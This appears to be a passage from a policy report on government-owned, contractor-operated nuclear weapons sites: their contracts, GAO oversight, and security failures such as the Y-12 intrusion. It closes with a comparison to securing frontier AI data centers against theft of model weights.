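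DuPont also gave up its patents, but some contractors can now keep theirs. Until 1980 the government usually took title to inventions made under its contracts. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year let universities, other nonprofits and small businesses claim title instead, including when they run a federal laboratory. A university may therefore own the patent on something its staff invented at public expense in a laboratory the government owns. The department can still keep title to inventions from its nuclear weapons and naval propulsion programs.

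An operator that spends federal money on the government's mission is not necessarily part of the government for tax purposes. When New Mexico taxed the contractors at Sandia and Los Alamos, the federal government argued that they shared its constitutional immunity from state taxes. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court called their agreements with the government "a unique species of contract" and said that ordinary terms for agents and principals could hardly describe them. But it found that the contractors had "substantial autonomy" in their operations and purchasing, and held that they were separate enough from the government to owe the tax.

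The federal government presumably ended up paying most of the tax anyway, because it reimburses its operators' costs. The ruling still matters for the division of roles because it means an operator can be under close federal direction, with almost no money of its own at stake, and legally remain a private party.

### Laboratories as research centers

Sixteen of the sites under these contracts are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a research body that a contractor runs in a long-term relationship with one agency. Federal rules reserve FFRDCs for special long-term needs that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. In the mid-2020s there were 42 FFRDCs across 11 agencies.

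Under the Department of Energy's standard clause, *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024), a national laboratory's management and operating contract is also the agreement that sets up the center. The clause gives the operator more access to government data and other companies' proprietary data than a normal contractor would have. The department reviews whether it still needs the center before it extends or competes the contract, and must do so at least every five years. The FAR Council's *RFO Part 35 Model Text* (2025), part of the 2025 rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, keeps a separate set of rules for these centers.

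Because of that access, the government worries about an operator's other business. In the 1950s the Air Force hired an engineering firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to coordinate the companies building its intercontinental missiles. The firm agreed not to bid for missile hardware and put the coordinating work in a separate subsidiary. But in 1958 it merged with a manufacturer to form TRW, which wanted to compete for defense production and keep the coordinating job. Rival companies objected. GAO thought only the government could properly do the coordinating work and wanted the Air Force to bring it in-house. The House committee in charge rejected this, and in 1960 an independent nonprofit took over the work. Dale and Moy call this the first time Congress endorsed the role of such centers. If the committee had agreed with GAO, many of them might have become government laboratories with civil service staff.

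The centers can also compete with private companies. When Oak Ridge began desalination research in 1961, the National Association of Manufacturers complained that private companies should have had a chance to bid. The Atomic Energy Commission dismissed the complaint. Today, another agency that wants to use a center must show that the work would not put the center in direct competition with U.S. private industry.

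### GAO and the policy of least interference

In its early decades the system left most of the control with the operators. GAO's *Contract Reform Is Progressing, but Full Implementation Will Take Years* (1996) describes an unwritten policy of "least interference" that amounted to blind faith in the contractors. The department often didn't know what its operators were doing, and it paid nearly every cost they submitted. GAO had been criticizing this since the late 1980s, and in 1990 it put the department's contract management on its list of federal activities especially vulnerable to fraud, waste and mismanagement. The Secretary of Energy acknowledged to Congress in May 1993 that the department was not adequately in control of its contractors.

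A reform team made 48 recommendations in February 1994, mainly to add the discipline that the wartime contracts had lacked. Operators would have to compete for their contracts and work toward stated goals, and they would earn more if they kept costs down.

By late 1996 the department said it had carried out 47 of the 48 recommendations, but nine of those fell short of what the reform team had asked for. Practice changed more slowly than policy. Between July 1994 and August 1996, the department made 16 of 24 decisions on new contracts without competition, and those 16 contracts had been running for 35 years on average. In three large cases it announced that it would keep the operator before negotiating the terms, which tends to weaken a buyer's bargaining position.

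The new incentives were also harder to design than they sounded. A bonus for coming in under a target cost rewards real savings only if the target is realistic. Suppose a job costs $8 million, but the parties agree on a target of $10 million and let the operator keep half of any savings. The operator then earns $1 million without reducing costs. GAO looked at two early contracts of this type and found that one operator collected its incentive without performing any better, while both parties to the other contract thought the incentive had helped.

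Twenty years later, some areas had improved. GAO had taken the department's science laboratories off the high-risk list in 2009, and in 2013 it narrowed the listing again, to contracts and projects worth at least $750 million. But competition remained limited. In the 2015 fiscal year, the department spent almost $19 billion through 22 management and operating contracts, close to three quarters of all its spending. About half of this contract spending went through contracts that the department had awarded without competition or after receiving only one offer. For 16 of the 22 contracts, the department's planning documents covered only extending the contract or holding a competition for a similar one.

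The Department of Energy used alternatives to the management and operating contract at Rocky Flats in Colorado and Fernald in Ohio, former weapons sites where the remaining job was to clean up and close. Those contracts were aimed at finishing the work. After GAO's 2016 report, the department began requiring its offices to document what they learned whenever they tried something other than a single contract for a whole site.

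I doubt negligence alone explains the lack of competition. Few organizations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the incumbent knows the site better than anyone. According to the acquisition rules, the government often has little ability to create competition or replace a contractor for such work. Better procurement can reduce this drawback of the arrangement but probably not remove it.

### New operators at Los Alamos

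The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 until 2006 without ever having to compete for the contract. A run of security and financial scandals around the turn of the century led the Secretary of Energy to announce in 2003 that the department would open the contract to bids. The winner was Los Alamos National Security, a company that the university had formed with the engineering group Bechtel and two other firms. It took over in June 2006.

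The department hoped for industrial discipline and was willing to pay for it. The university had been earning less than $10 million a year, and the new company could earn more than $70 million. The drum burst eight years later. In 2015 the department decided not to let the contract run to its maximum length, and Triad replaced the company in November 2018.

The larger fee didn't prevent the accident, though one accident can't prove that it made the laboratory less careful. Little changed each time a new operator took over. The University of California has been part of all three operators, and the great majority of the staff kept working there under a new employer's name. The department showed that it could remove an operator for poor performance without stopping the work, as the model is meant to allow, but it is less clear that this changed the habits of the people who packed the drums.

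### Britain takes the operator back

Britain has gone further by taking a GOCO facility back under government control. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads at two sites in Berkshire, became a GOCO facility in 1993. By 2020 the operator was a consortium of the American companies Lockheed Martin and Jacobs and the British company Serco. In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the arrangement, and on July 1, 2021 it took over the company that employed the staff.

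The ministry said it wanted a simpler relationship and more agility in managing the nuclear deterrent. It also had other reasons to be dissatisfied. Mensa, a new warhead assembly plant, was about six years late by 2020, and its expected cost had risen from about £0.7 billion to £1.8 billion. The government bore most of that risk under the contract.

Ministers did not turn the staff into civil servants, however. AWE remained a company with its own board, but the ministry now owned its shares. This removed the private shareholders and their profit while keeping some of the distance from government that attracts people to GOCO employers. It is a fourth option besides GOCO and its two usual alternatives, and it has received little attention in the American debate. The case is weaker as evidence that private operation fails, because Mensa's problems also came from a bad contract and from starting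 construction before the design was ready, and a public owner can make both mistakes.

### The case for leaving operators alone

Defenders of the American model accept that the department once supervised too little, but many think it has since overcorrected. In 2015 a commission set up by Congress and led by Jared Cohon and T. J. Glauthier found that trust between the department and its laboratories had broken down in places and that detailed oversight was adding cost and delay. It wanted the department to go back to deciding what the laboratories should do and let the operators decide how to do it.

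The government hires an operator for its judgment. If federal staff have to approve each purchase, conference trip and safety procedure, the government is paying a fee for management while its own staff, who know the work less well, do the managing. The best managers may also leave. Department officials told GAO that they liked these contracts partly because they need fewer federal staff, an advantage that disappears if federal staff review every decision.

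GAO's auditors and the commission had partly different concerns. An agency can insist on honest accounts and measurable results, and dismiss an operator that fails, without approving the operator's travel. But the department learns much of what it knows about a site from the operator's own audits and reports, so it can safely relax its control only where it has an independent way to find out that something has gone wrong. Unlike a late building or a burst drum, a successful theft of secrets may never come to light without an auditor's help.

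## Who answers for security at these sites, and how well has it worked?

Several organizations would share the blame if someone stole a bomb design or a few kilograms of plutonium from one of these sites. Congress writes the secrecy laws, and the Department of Energy decides what kind of attack a site has to withstand. A field office oversees the operator, which writes and carries out a security plan, sometimes with guards from another company. Inspectors from outside the site check all of them.

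### From the law to the guard post

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

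The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the first act, allows life imprisonment for anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Someone who passes it on without that intent, but with reason to believe it would have that effect, can get ten years. An operator's employees face the same penalties as federal employees.

Anyone who works with Restricted Data also needs a clearance from the department. A Q clearance gives access to the most sensitive weapons information, and an L clearance to less sensitive material. The employer requests the clearance, federal investigators check the applicant's background, and a department official grants or refuses it. An operator can therefore choose its staff but needs the department's approval before they can see Restricted Data. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), many cleared employees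 must also pass the Human Reliability Program. The program covers people with access to certain nuclear materials, explosive devices and facilities, and keeps checking them for mental illness, drug use and anything else that might impair their judgment.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) traces the rest of the chain at six sites that hold weapons-grade plutonium or uranium, starting with a classified document in which the department's security office describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat. The department issued new versions in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008, and the 2008 version assumed a generally smaller and less capable group of terrorists than the 2005 version. Defending against stronger attackers takes more guards and barriers, so the document largely determines how much the government has to spend on security.

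The operator assesses its site against that threat and writes a plan listing the site's weaknesses and defenses. By approving the plan, federal officials accept whatever risk it leaves. Field office staff then oversee the daily work. In principle, the government answers for underestimating the threat or approving a weak plan, and the operator answers for failing to carry the plan out.

The guards, whom the department calls the protective force, complicate this because their employer varied by site. In 2008 the six sites had 2,339 unionized guards and 376 supervisors, all of them contractor employees, and some sites had armed them with machine guns and grenade launchers. The guards worked for the operator at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, and at Idaho National Laboratory, and for one of the operator's subcontractors at Los Alamos. At Y-12, the Nevada Test Site and the Savannah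 River Site in South Carolina, the government hired a guard company directly. At those three sites, neither the operator nor the guard company could give the other orders.

The department has an independent oversight office that inspects the sites and tests their plans. GAO found that the guards performed effectively in most of these inspections, though one site's force received a "needs improvement" rating in 2008. The department's Inspector General investigates specific complaints and incidents, and GAO reports to Congress. None of the three runs a site, so they rely on others to fix the faults they find.

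### Wartime spies

The most damaging known thefts from these sites happened before most of this chain existed. The Army ran security for the Manhattan Project, where Soviet intelligence had several sources. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with a British delegation, and the Americans accepted Britain's word that he was reliable. David Greenglass was an Army machinist there. Theodore Hall was 18 when the laboratory recruited him from Harvard. At Oak Ridge, the Army assigned George Koval, a soldier trained by Soviet military intelligence, to monitor radiation.

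The operators deserve little of the blame for this. The Army decided whom to let in, and had itself assigned Greenglass and Koval to the project. It failed to identify them as spies even though it had far more power over the project's staff than the Department of Energy has today.

The government responded by tightening its vetting. Under the 1946 act, the FBI had to investigate people before they could access Restricted Data. By then the information had already reached the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Fuchs confessed only in 1950, and Hall never stood trial. Koval's spying became widely known in 2007, when Russia honored him after his death.

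### The Los Alamos affair of 1999

Half a century later, American investigators suspected that China had obtained information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. They focused on Wen Ho Lee, a computer scientist at Los Alamos, and the laboratory fired him in March 1999. Prosecutors charged Lee with mishandling classified files but never with spying. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one of 59 counts. The judge apologized for how the government had treated him.

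A House committee led by Christopher Cox had accused China of stealing information on seven types of American warhead. President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association. A four-member panel led by former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months.

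The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) said that, despite isolated shortcomings, the laboratories had developed some of the most advanced physical security technology in the world. It harshly criticized almost every other aspect of their security. Background checks for clearances could take years, and tens of thousands of cases were waiting. Laboratories periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost. In some cases, foreign scientists on temporary assignments supervised employees who held clearances. Many counterintelligence officers worked part-time and had little experience or funding.

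The panel put much of this down to blurred responsibility. So many layers of the department shared responsibility for security that "no one has enough to make a difference", and the laboratories' security reports went to many offices but not to anyone with the authority to act. Senior officials described the field offices as a shadow headquarters that lobbied Congress for its own priorities. The department had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years, so staff who disliked a reform could usually outlast the person who had ordered it. They were slow to carry out even a February 1998 presidential order on counterintelligence.

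Most of these complaints concern divisions within the federal government. The panel also criticized the laboratories for a deep-rooted disregard of security, but it did not propose replacing the operators with civil servants. It wanted Congress to move the weapons work into a new agency with simpler lines of authority, either partly independent within the department or entirely outside it. It expected even a complete reorganization to matter less than the attitudes of the people who worked at the laboratories.

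The panel was less certain how much harm the poor security had done. It wrote that the evidence supported plausible inferences about espionage but did not prove who had taken what, and that the actual damage might be unknowable. Its comparison with other agencies was also weak. The panel cited NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) as organizations that combined good science with respectable security. But most of NASA's work is open, and DARPA mainly pays others to do research and has no laboratories of its own to guard.

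Congress chose to create a partly independent agency. Senators Pete Domenici and Jon Kyl had proposed one that would run its own affairs with limited oversight from the Secretary of Energy, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs*. The resulting National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began work in March 2000 and now oversees eight GOCO sites, including Los Alamos, Sandia, Pantex and Y-12.

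Two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared at Los Alamos within months of the NNSA's opening, and later turned up. Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000) reported Rudman's complaint that the department had done little to follow the panel's advice. It was too early then to judge the new agency, but in 2014 another commission set up by Congress, led by the former executive Norman Augustine and the retired admiral Richard Mies, concluded that the NNSA experiment had failed as a reform of governance. Congress had intended to simplify the lines of authority, but NNSA officials still answered to the department, whose own security, legal and budget offices also had a say.

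### Three intruders at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three antiwar activists cut through the fences around the building at Y-12 that stores highly enriched uranium and defaced its outer wall. One of them was an 82-year-old nun (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*). They did not get inside, but they reached the building even though Y-12 was spending about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country.

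The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes in unusual detail how responsibility failed. NNSA had one contract with the operator, B&W Y-12, which looked after the alarms, cameras and barriers. It had a separate one with a guard company, WSI-Oak Ridge, whose officers depended on that equipment.

A camera covering the place where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. The outage affected the guards most, but the operator set repair priorities and had classed cameras as repairs that could wait. Guards often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it. The repair backlog grew because some of the operator's maintenance workers were installing a new $85 million security system. The guard company raised many concerns about the new system, but the operator's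 project manager put off many of them as later improvements.

Similar problems had occurred at the same plant a few years earlier. In 2006 the Inspector General reported that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company had a chance to correct the measurements before construction but didn't. The operator also collected $525,000 for completing three security upgrades, although it finished two of them after the deadline.

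The field office was the only body with authority over both contractors, and it did little about the repairs. Federal officials there received a daily list of broken equipment. They told investigators that under NNSA's new system of contractor governance, they could no longer intervene once the operator had identified the problem and put a stopgap in place, such as sending a guard to check each alarm. One official said they had instructions to judge whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how. Three years later, the Cohon and Glauthier commission recommended a similar division of labor.

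NNSA rated Y-12's security highly, but it based those ratings on the field office's quarterly reports, which were based on the contractors' self-assessments. An independent test in May 2012 had also gone well, but it covered only the alarms. Nobody had assessed the combined effect of the broken devices on the site's security.

The government shares responsibility with its contractors for the breach at Y-12, because it made some of the decisions that weakened security there. NNSA dropped a planned barrier around the uranium building before the building was completed in 2008, and officials disagreed about whether it did so to save money. In December 2011, NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget. The guard company responded by ending nightly patrols of the interior and preparing to cut 70 jobs.

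The first person to lose his job was the guard who had answered the alarm. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, protested in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he was the one who had caught the intruders, but the Inspector General reported that he noticed them only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. Even if he responded badly, that doesn't explain why a camera had not worked since winter.

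NNSA also ordered the operator to show why it should not lose its contract, and moved the guard contract under the operator, making one company responsible for both the equipment and the guards. The operator reclassified the cameras as critical within a day and began repairs, and the guard company dropped its planned job cuts. NNSA considered requiring federal approval for stopgap measures, as it already did at Pantex.

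During the follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of a written test for the guards in a guard official's patrol vehicle, the day before officers were due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the inspectors had to rewrite the test. According to its *Special Report*, the email that had circulated the test asked for comments on the questions but lacked detailed instructions for keeping them secret. Guards at Oak Ridge had faced accusations of compromised tests going back to the mid-1980s. Outside inspections lose much of their value if the people being inspected can prepare for the exact questions.

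B&W ended WSI's contract that autumn, and a new operator took over Y-12 in 2014. A jury convicted the three activists of sabotage, but an appeals court overturned that verdict in 2015, after they had spent two years in prison.

### Contractors' networks

The sites keep much of their weapons information on computers, and securing it also depends on the subcontractors that sell operators equipment and services. In *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), GAO checked NNSA and seven site contractors against six basic practices, such as deciding who is responsible for which risk and monitoring systems continuously. For ordinary computer systems, including those used to design weapons, NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices and the contractors had fully adopted three. NNSA had fully adopted none of them for the software that controls factory machines and buildings.

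NNSA's rules required operators to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. Three of the seven operators did not believe this was part of their contract. An NNSA official had proposed including this oversight in the annual performance rating, but the agency could not show that it had done so. NNSA therefore had little assurance that sensitive information was safe once an operator passed it to another company.

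NNSA closed this gap in instructions fairly easily. It clarified the duty in December 2022 and issued a revised directive in September 2024 that requires operators to monitor subcontractors and makes that monitoring part of their yearly evaluation. GAO has since closed all nine of its recommendations. Most were for strategies, assigned roles and clearer rules, so their closure shows that NNSA has issued better instructions, but not how well the networks would hold up against a foreign intelligence service.

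### Insiders, and the fear of losing a contract

Insiders have proved a harder problem. In 2011, after an Army intelligence analyst leaked many classified documents, President Obama ordered every agency that handles such material to set up a program to detect disloyal or careless employees. The Department of Energy started its program in 2014, but by 2023 it had not fully met seven of the government's 26 minimum standards. The department could not monitor activity on all its classified networks and did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had.

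Part of the trouble was at headquarters. A senior official in the security office was supposed to direct the program, but the counterintelligence office ran the center that analyzed suspicious cases and did not always let that official see them. In 2022 the Director of National Intelligence told the Secretary of Energy that this arrangement put the department at greater risk. NASA, which the department had asked for help, found in 2021 that 16 of the 18 risks and challenges it had identified six years earlier remained unresolved, and withdrew. Some department officials had told NASA that more documentation might lead to more accountability, which they apparently saw as a reason not to document more.

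The remaining problems were between the department and its contractors. The department's order required contractors to support the program but did not specify what to report, when or to whom. The head of one laboratory's working group said the program had told such groups that contractors own the insider risk at their sites, but the President's 2011 order made the head of the agency responsible for the program. The department and its contractors could therefore each regard the other as responsible.

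A more basic reason contractors failed to pass information to the analysis center was that they feared losing their contracts, according to GAO's summary of a review by the DOE Office of Inspector General (2023). The reforms of the 1990s were meant to make operators worry about that. An operator whose contract depends on a clean record has a reason not to report a suspicious employee, and the government may then miss a pattern that only shows up across several sites.

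The department revised its order in December 2024. The analysis center now reports to the senior official, and the local working groups have 14 specific duties instead of four vague ones. By May 2026, GAO considered five of its seven recommendations implemented and two, on tracking reviewers' findings and assessing the program's resources, partly addressed. The new order specifies what contractors must report, but it can't do much about their reluctance to report unless the department also treats problems they report early more leniently than those it discovers itself.

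### Do federally run sites do better?

The division between owner and operator may have caused the failures in these cases, since each can leave a problem to the other. Or it may be that any organization with thousands of people and valuable secrets will suffer such failures, whoever employs the staff.

Federal agencies that run their own sites have had many security failures. In August 2007, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about a day and a half. The Air Force owned the bases, employed the crews and guarded the weapons itself. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, both federal employees, sold secrets to Moscow for years before anyone caught them. Edward Snowden worked for a contractor, but he took files from the NSA, which the government runs.

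These examples, like the wartime spy cases, show that federal control doesn't eliminate disloyalty or carelessness. They don't show which type of site fails more often, because the sites differ in size and in what they protect, and many breaches never become public.

Divided responsibility better explains why problems persist after people have noticed them. At Y-12, the guards, the operator and the field office all knew about the broken equipment. In the cybersecurity and insider-threat reviews, some of those involved also knew of a weakness, but it was unclear who had to fix it or whom to tell. However, the division between government and contractor was only one of several divisions. The security and counterintelligence offices that failed to share cases were both federal, and so were most of the overlapping authorities that Rudman's panel complained about.

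Pantex was a GOCO facility under the same agency as Y-12, but its operator employed the guards, treated cameras as critical equipment and needed federal approval for stopgap measures. This suggests that careful contract terms can avoid some of Y-12's problems without changing who owns or runs the site. However, this is only one comparison, and Pantex had its own difficulties with its guards.

### Whether to make the guards federal employees

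In 2007 the guards at Pantex went on strike for 44 days, partly over stricter fitness and combat standards that older guards feared they could not meet. Temporary replacements protected the plant. A coalition of guards' unions wanted the government to hire its members, mainly so that they could retire earlier on better pensions. As federal employees, they would no longer have been able to strike legally.

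The Department of Energy had considered replacing contractor guards with federal ones several times. A 1992 review found no clear evidence that federal guards would save much money or improve security, and a 1997 report favored other remedies. In 2004 a study group recommended federal guards, to get more uniform training and better support for combat units, but the department did not follow its advice. Two NNSA studies in 2008 made no firm recommendation. The department decided against the change in January 2009 and later told a Senate subcommittee that it could deal with many of the concerns while keeping contractors.

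GAO's 2010 review did not clearly favor either contractor guards or a federal force, and GAO thought either could work if well managed. Contractors could hire and dismiss guards more quickly, while a federal force could move guards between sites more easily and might give the department a better view of what they were doing. GAO couldn't reliably estimate the difference in cost, because it depended on choices the department had not made, such as how much overtime to schedule. Many guards would probably have taken a pay cut under existing federal rules if they had become federal employees, and they would not have qualified for the early retirement they wanted.

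The department already employs one armed federal force, the agents who drive nuclear weapons and materials between sites. There were 363 of them in 2008. New agents trained for 21 weeks, compared with 9 to 16 for the contractors' guards, and agents spent about a third of their working time in training. Their managers were also federal employees, under a single command, which gave the force an advantage in uniformity. The force had also had labor disputes that needed careful handling. Because the agents protect convoys on public roads, their record is weak evidence about who should guard a building.

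Making the guards federal would not by itself have fixed security at Y-12, because the operator would still have maintained the cameras and the guards would still have depended on it for repairs. Some department officials similarly warned GAO that federal guards might make the division of roles with the contractors who did other security work less clear. NNSA's 2012 change dealt with the problem more directly by putting one company in charge of both the guards and their equipment. It also made the government more dependent on that company's account of how well both were working.

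## How does protecting a frontier cluster differ from protecting a weapons plant?

At Y-12, the fences, cameras and guards had to keep people away from a building full of uranium. A frontier cluster needs fences too, but an attacker could steal its most valuable contents remotely, over the network. Ordinary data center rules don't adequately address that risk. The main finding of FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* is that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind.

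In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft for the SL5 Task Force on what a developer would need to defend against the strongest attackers. They assume an operation of the SL5 class on RAND's scale, in which about 1,000 experts have a budget of up to $1 billion. These attackers have methods years ahead of anything public and can use access that a state has built up over decades.

### What the SL5 draft would require

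A developer would do all its SL5 work on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside world. The network could still join several sites, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links. The machines that hold the model weights would sit in smaller, more isolated networks within it, called weight enclaves. The developer would train, fine-tune and run models inside these enclaves, and each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility.

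An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write code and try it out there, as researchers routinely do on an ordinary cluster. AI models run their research experiments elsewhere on the air-gapped network, in confined environments with few privileges.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second. This slows a thief who has beaten every other defense undetected, because weights are normally far larger than the answers a model needs to send out. But the limit gives less protection when it has to allow more legitimate traffic. Suppose 10,000 AI agents in an enclave each send out 50 words a second, at about six bytes a word. That is three megabytes a second, and a thief who took over the whole channel could remove two terabytes of weights in about eight days.

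Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less out of the enclave. A developer could strip out a model's written reasoning and release only its answers, or release the outline of an experiment and have weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify how large the limit should be.

The building has to keep signals from escaping as well as control people's access. An eavesdropper can reconstruct data from the faint radio waves that computers give off, so the protected rooms need shielding and filtered power. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows, and staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors. The racks that process the most sensitive models get a second shield, which weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside.

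Some of the protection has to be built into the chips. A chip ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, which leaves them exposed while it works. The draft therefore calls for chips that stop the surrounding computer from reading their memory, encrypt what they send to each other and detect tampering. Commercial chips fell short of this in early 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for part of their isolation, and chipmakers did not claim to protect against physical attack. Designers have to include these features before manufacturing starts, so a developer must ask for them years ahead.

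Finally, the draft sorts staff into five tiers. Applicants fill in a form modeled on the one for federal clearances, and the company also interviews applicants for the top two tiers and their references. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the highest tier.

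### What takes a government

A developer with enough money and patience could arrange most of these measures. The table separates what a company can do alone from what the state could add.

| Measure | What a company can do alone | What the state could add |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap, enclaves and data limits | Build and run them | Nothing essential |
| Shielded rooms | Build them to published federal specifications | Independent accreditation |
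| Encryption between sites | Install two commercial devices from different suppliers | Devices certified by the NSA for classified work |
| Trustworthy hardware | Negotiate with chipmakers and inspect samples | Access to the Trusted Foundry program, which vets chip suppliers |
| Staff vetting | Use disclosure forms, lawful records and interviews | Clearance investigations, or new legal powers |
| Testing and warnings | Hire commercial testers | Attack exercises by federal hackers, and classified intelligence |

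Little in the right-hand column depends on who owns the building. For instance, NSA-certified encryption devices are available to government contractors as well as agencies, and the Trusted Foundry program admits companies that work for the government. A developer could qualify for both while keeping its own data center.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes how federal agencies could supply much of the rest. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could test a developer's defenses, and the government could help screen employees, as it already does for transportation workers. Officials could also set up faster channels for sharing classified warnings. Developers and the government could agree to all this voluntarily, but Mitch and colleagues expect voluntary cooperation to improve security only in certain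 areas. They think binding federal standards would protect best against hostile states but would also burden the industry most. Neither voluntary agreements nor binding standards would require the government to own a cluster.

Vetting staff is harder. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are enough, and they present the two-person approval rule partly as a way to make up for this. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

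In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) called the US clearance process too slow for AI companies. Thiergart informally estimated that a very large share of their technical staff are not US citizens, and said some may hold positions that nobody else could fill. A developer could end up with either private checks that are too weak or government clearances that exclude people it needs.

Accreditation raises a similar question about who can be trusted to judge. At a weapons site, federal officials approve the operator's security plan. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the protected rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It gives some assurance because the specifications are public and detailed, but the certifier would work for a company that loses money every day the rooms stay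 closed.

Neither a contract nor a federal program can make up for starting late. The task force wants a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if suitable buildings and chips already exist. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that designing security into a data center is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

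### A vault for finished models

RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. In 2025, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a company could run models for users at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) partly answers this by describing an SL5 facility that engineers could build with proven technology, provided that it is used only for inference, which means running models that have already been trained.

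The design divides the data center into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes. A diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. Most break-ins depend on a two-way exchange, and an attacker who sent a malicious message through a diode could not receive a reply through it. For the most critical components, RAND wants designers to use formal methods, which means mathematically proving that a component meets its specification.

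The facility would have fixed software, little connectivity and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency could use it to analyze secret documents, but a developer could not train its next model or serve millions of customers there.

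IFP, a think tank, quotes RAND's estimates that such a center would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at enterprise scale. RAND also expressed high confidence that the center could protect weights, techniques and users' data for five years. These are forecasts for a design, and testers have not yet had even a year to attack a finished building.

Even the larger version would be cheap by the industry's standards. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that some analysts expect the biggest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027. Much of that money goes into general-purpose capacity, which RAND's design gives up.

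Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, arrived at a similar design by starting with the losses they wanted to prevent, listing the steps in running a data center, and removing every step and feature it could do without. The resulting center tolerates delays and interruptions, uses custom equipment and has no networking. It accepts few physical deliveries and needs very few people on site. They found limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose system, and found it useful to think of the data center as a "factory".

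RAND's facility resembles a weapons plant in having one product, few inputs and a settled process. But it can protect a model only once the weights arrive. If the developer trained that model on a cluster with SL3 protection, a foreign intelligence service may already have a copy. According to IFP, no commercial AI data center is close to SL5.

### Plutonium can go missing

A plant that handles plutonium can weigh it, measure its composition and compare the total with its records. If some is missing, the staff must find out whether the cause was theft or a mistake. The method has limits, because measurement errors add up and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Still, a thief has to physically remove the plutonium, which is heavy for its size and sets off radiation detectors at the gate.

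Someone who steals weights copies them and leaves the originals unchanged. The developer can't detect the theft by checking for missing files, so it has to monitor what crosses the cluster's boundary. The limit on outbound data serves this purpose, and Thiergart and colleagues also call for a running total of how much data has left and regular tests that try to smuggle some out. These measures are the closest equivalent to a weapons plant weighing its plutonium, but they work only if the developer knows every way data can leave, including on a drive in someone's pocket.

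Storage differs too. Dividing plutonium among four sites limits what a thief can take from any one of them, but keeping full copies of a model at four sites gives a thief four chances to steal the whole model. RAND's 2024 study considered weights in five settings, from training and research to a customer's own premises, and each additional setting can mean more copies. Concentrating the weights in a few enclaves therefore protects against theft better than spreading them out, though it also means a saboteur has to hit fewer sites.

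One advantage weights have over plutonium is that they can be encrypted, so a thief needs the key as well as the file. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses special devices that would keep weights in hardware custody. Such a device could be much simpler than an ordinary AI chip, which would make it easier to prove that it works as intended. The paper does not present this as a complete solution. A thief who did obtain usable weights could remove the model's safeguards and pass the result on to others.

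The other advantage is that weights lose value quickly, while plutonium stays usable for decades. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models with freely available weights trail the American frontier by about eight months, so others can often match what only a frontier developer can do today within about a year. A cluster may therefore need to protect any one model for only a few years. The exception is a model that can do AI research by itself. A rival could use a stolen copy to build a successor, and the copy's age would then hardly matter.

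### What researchers carry in their heads

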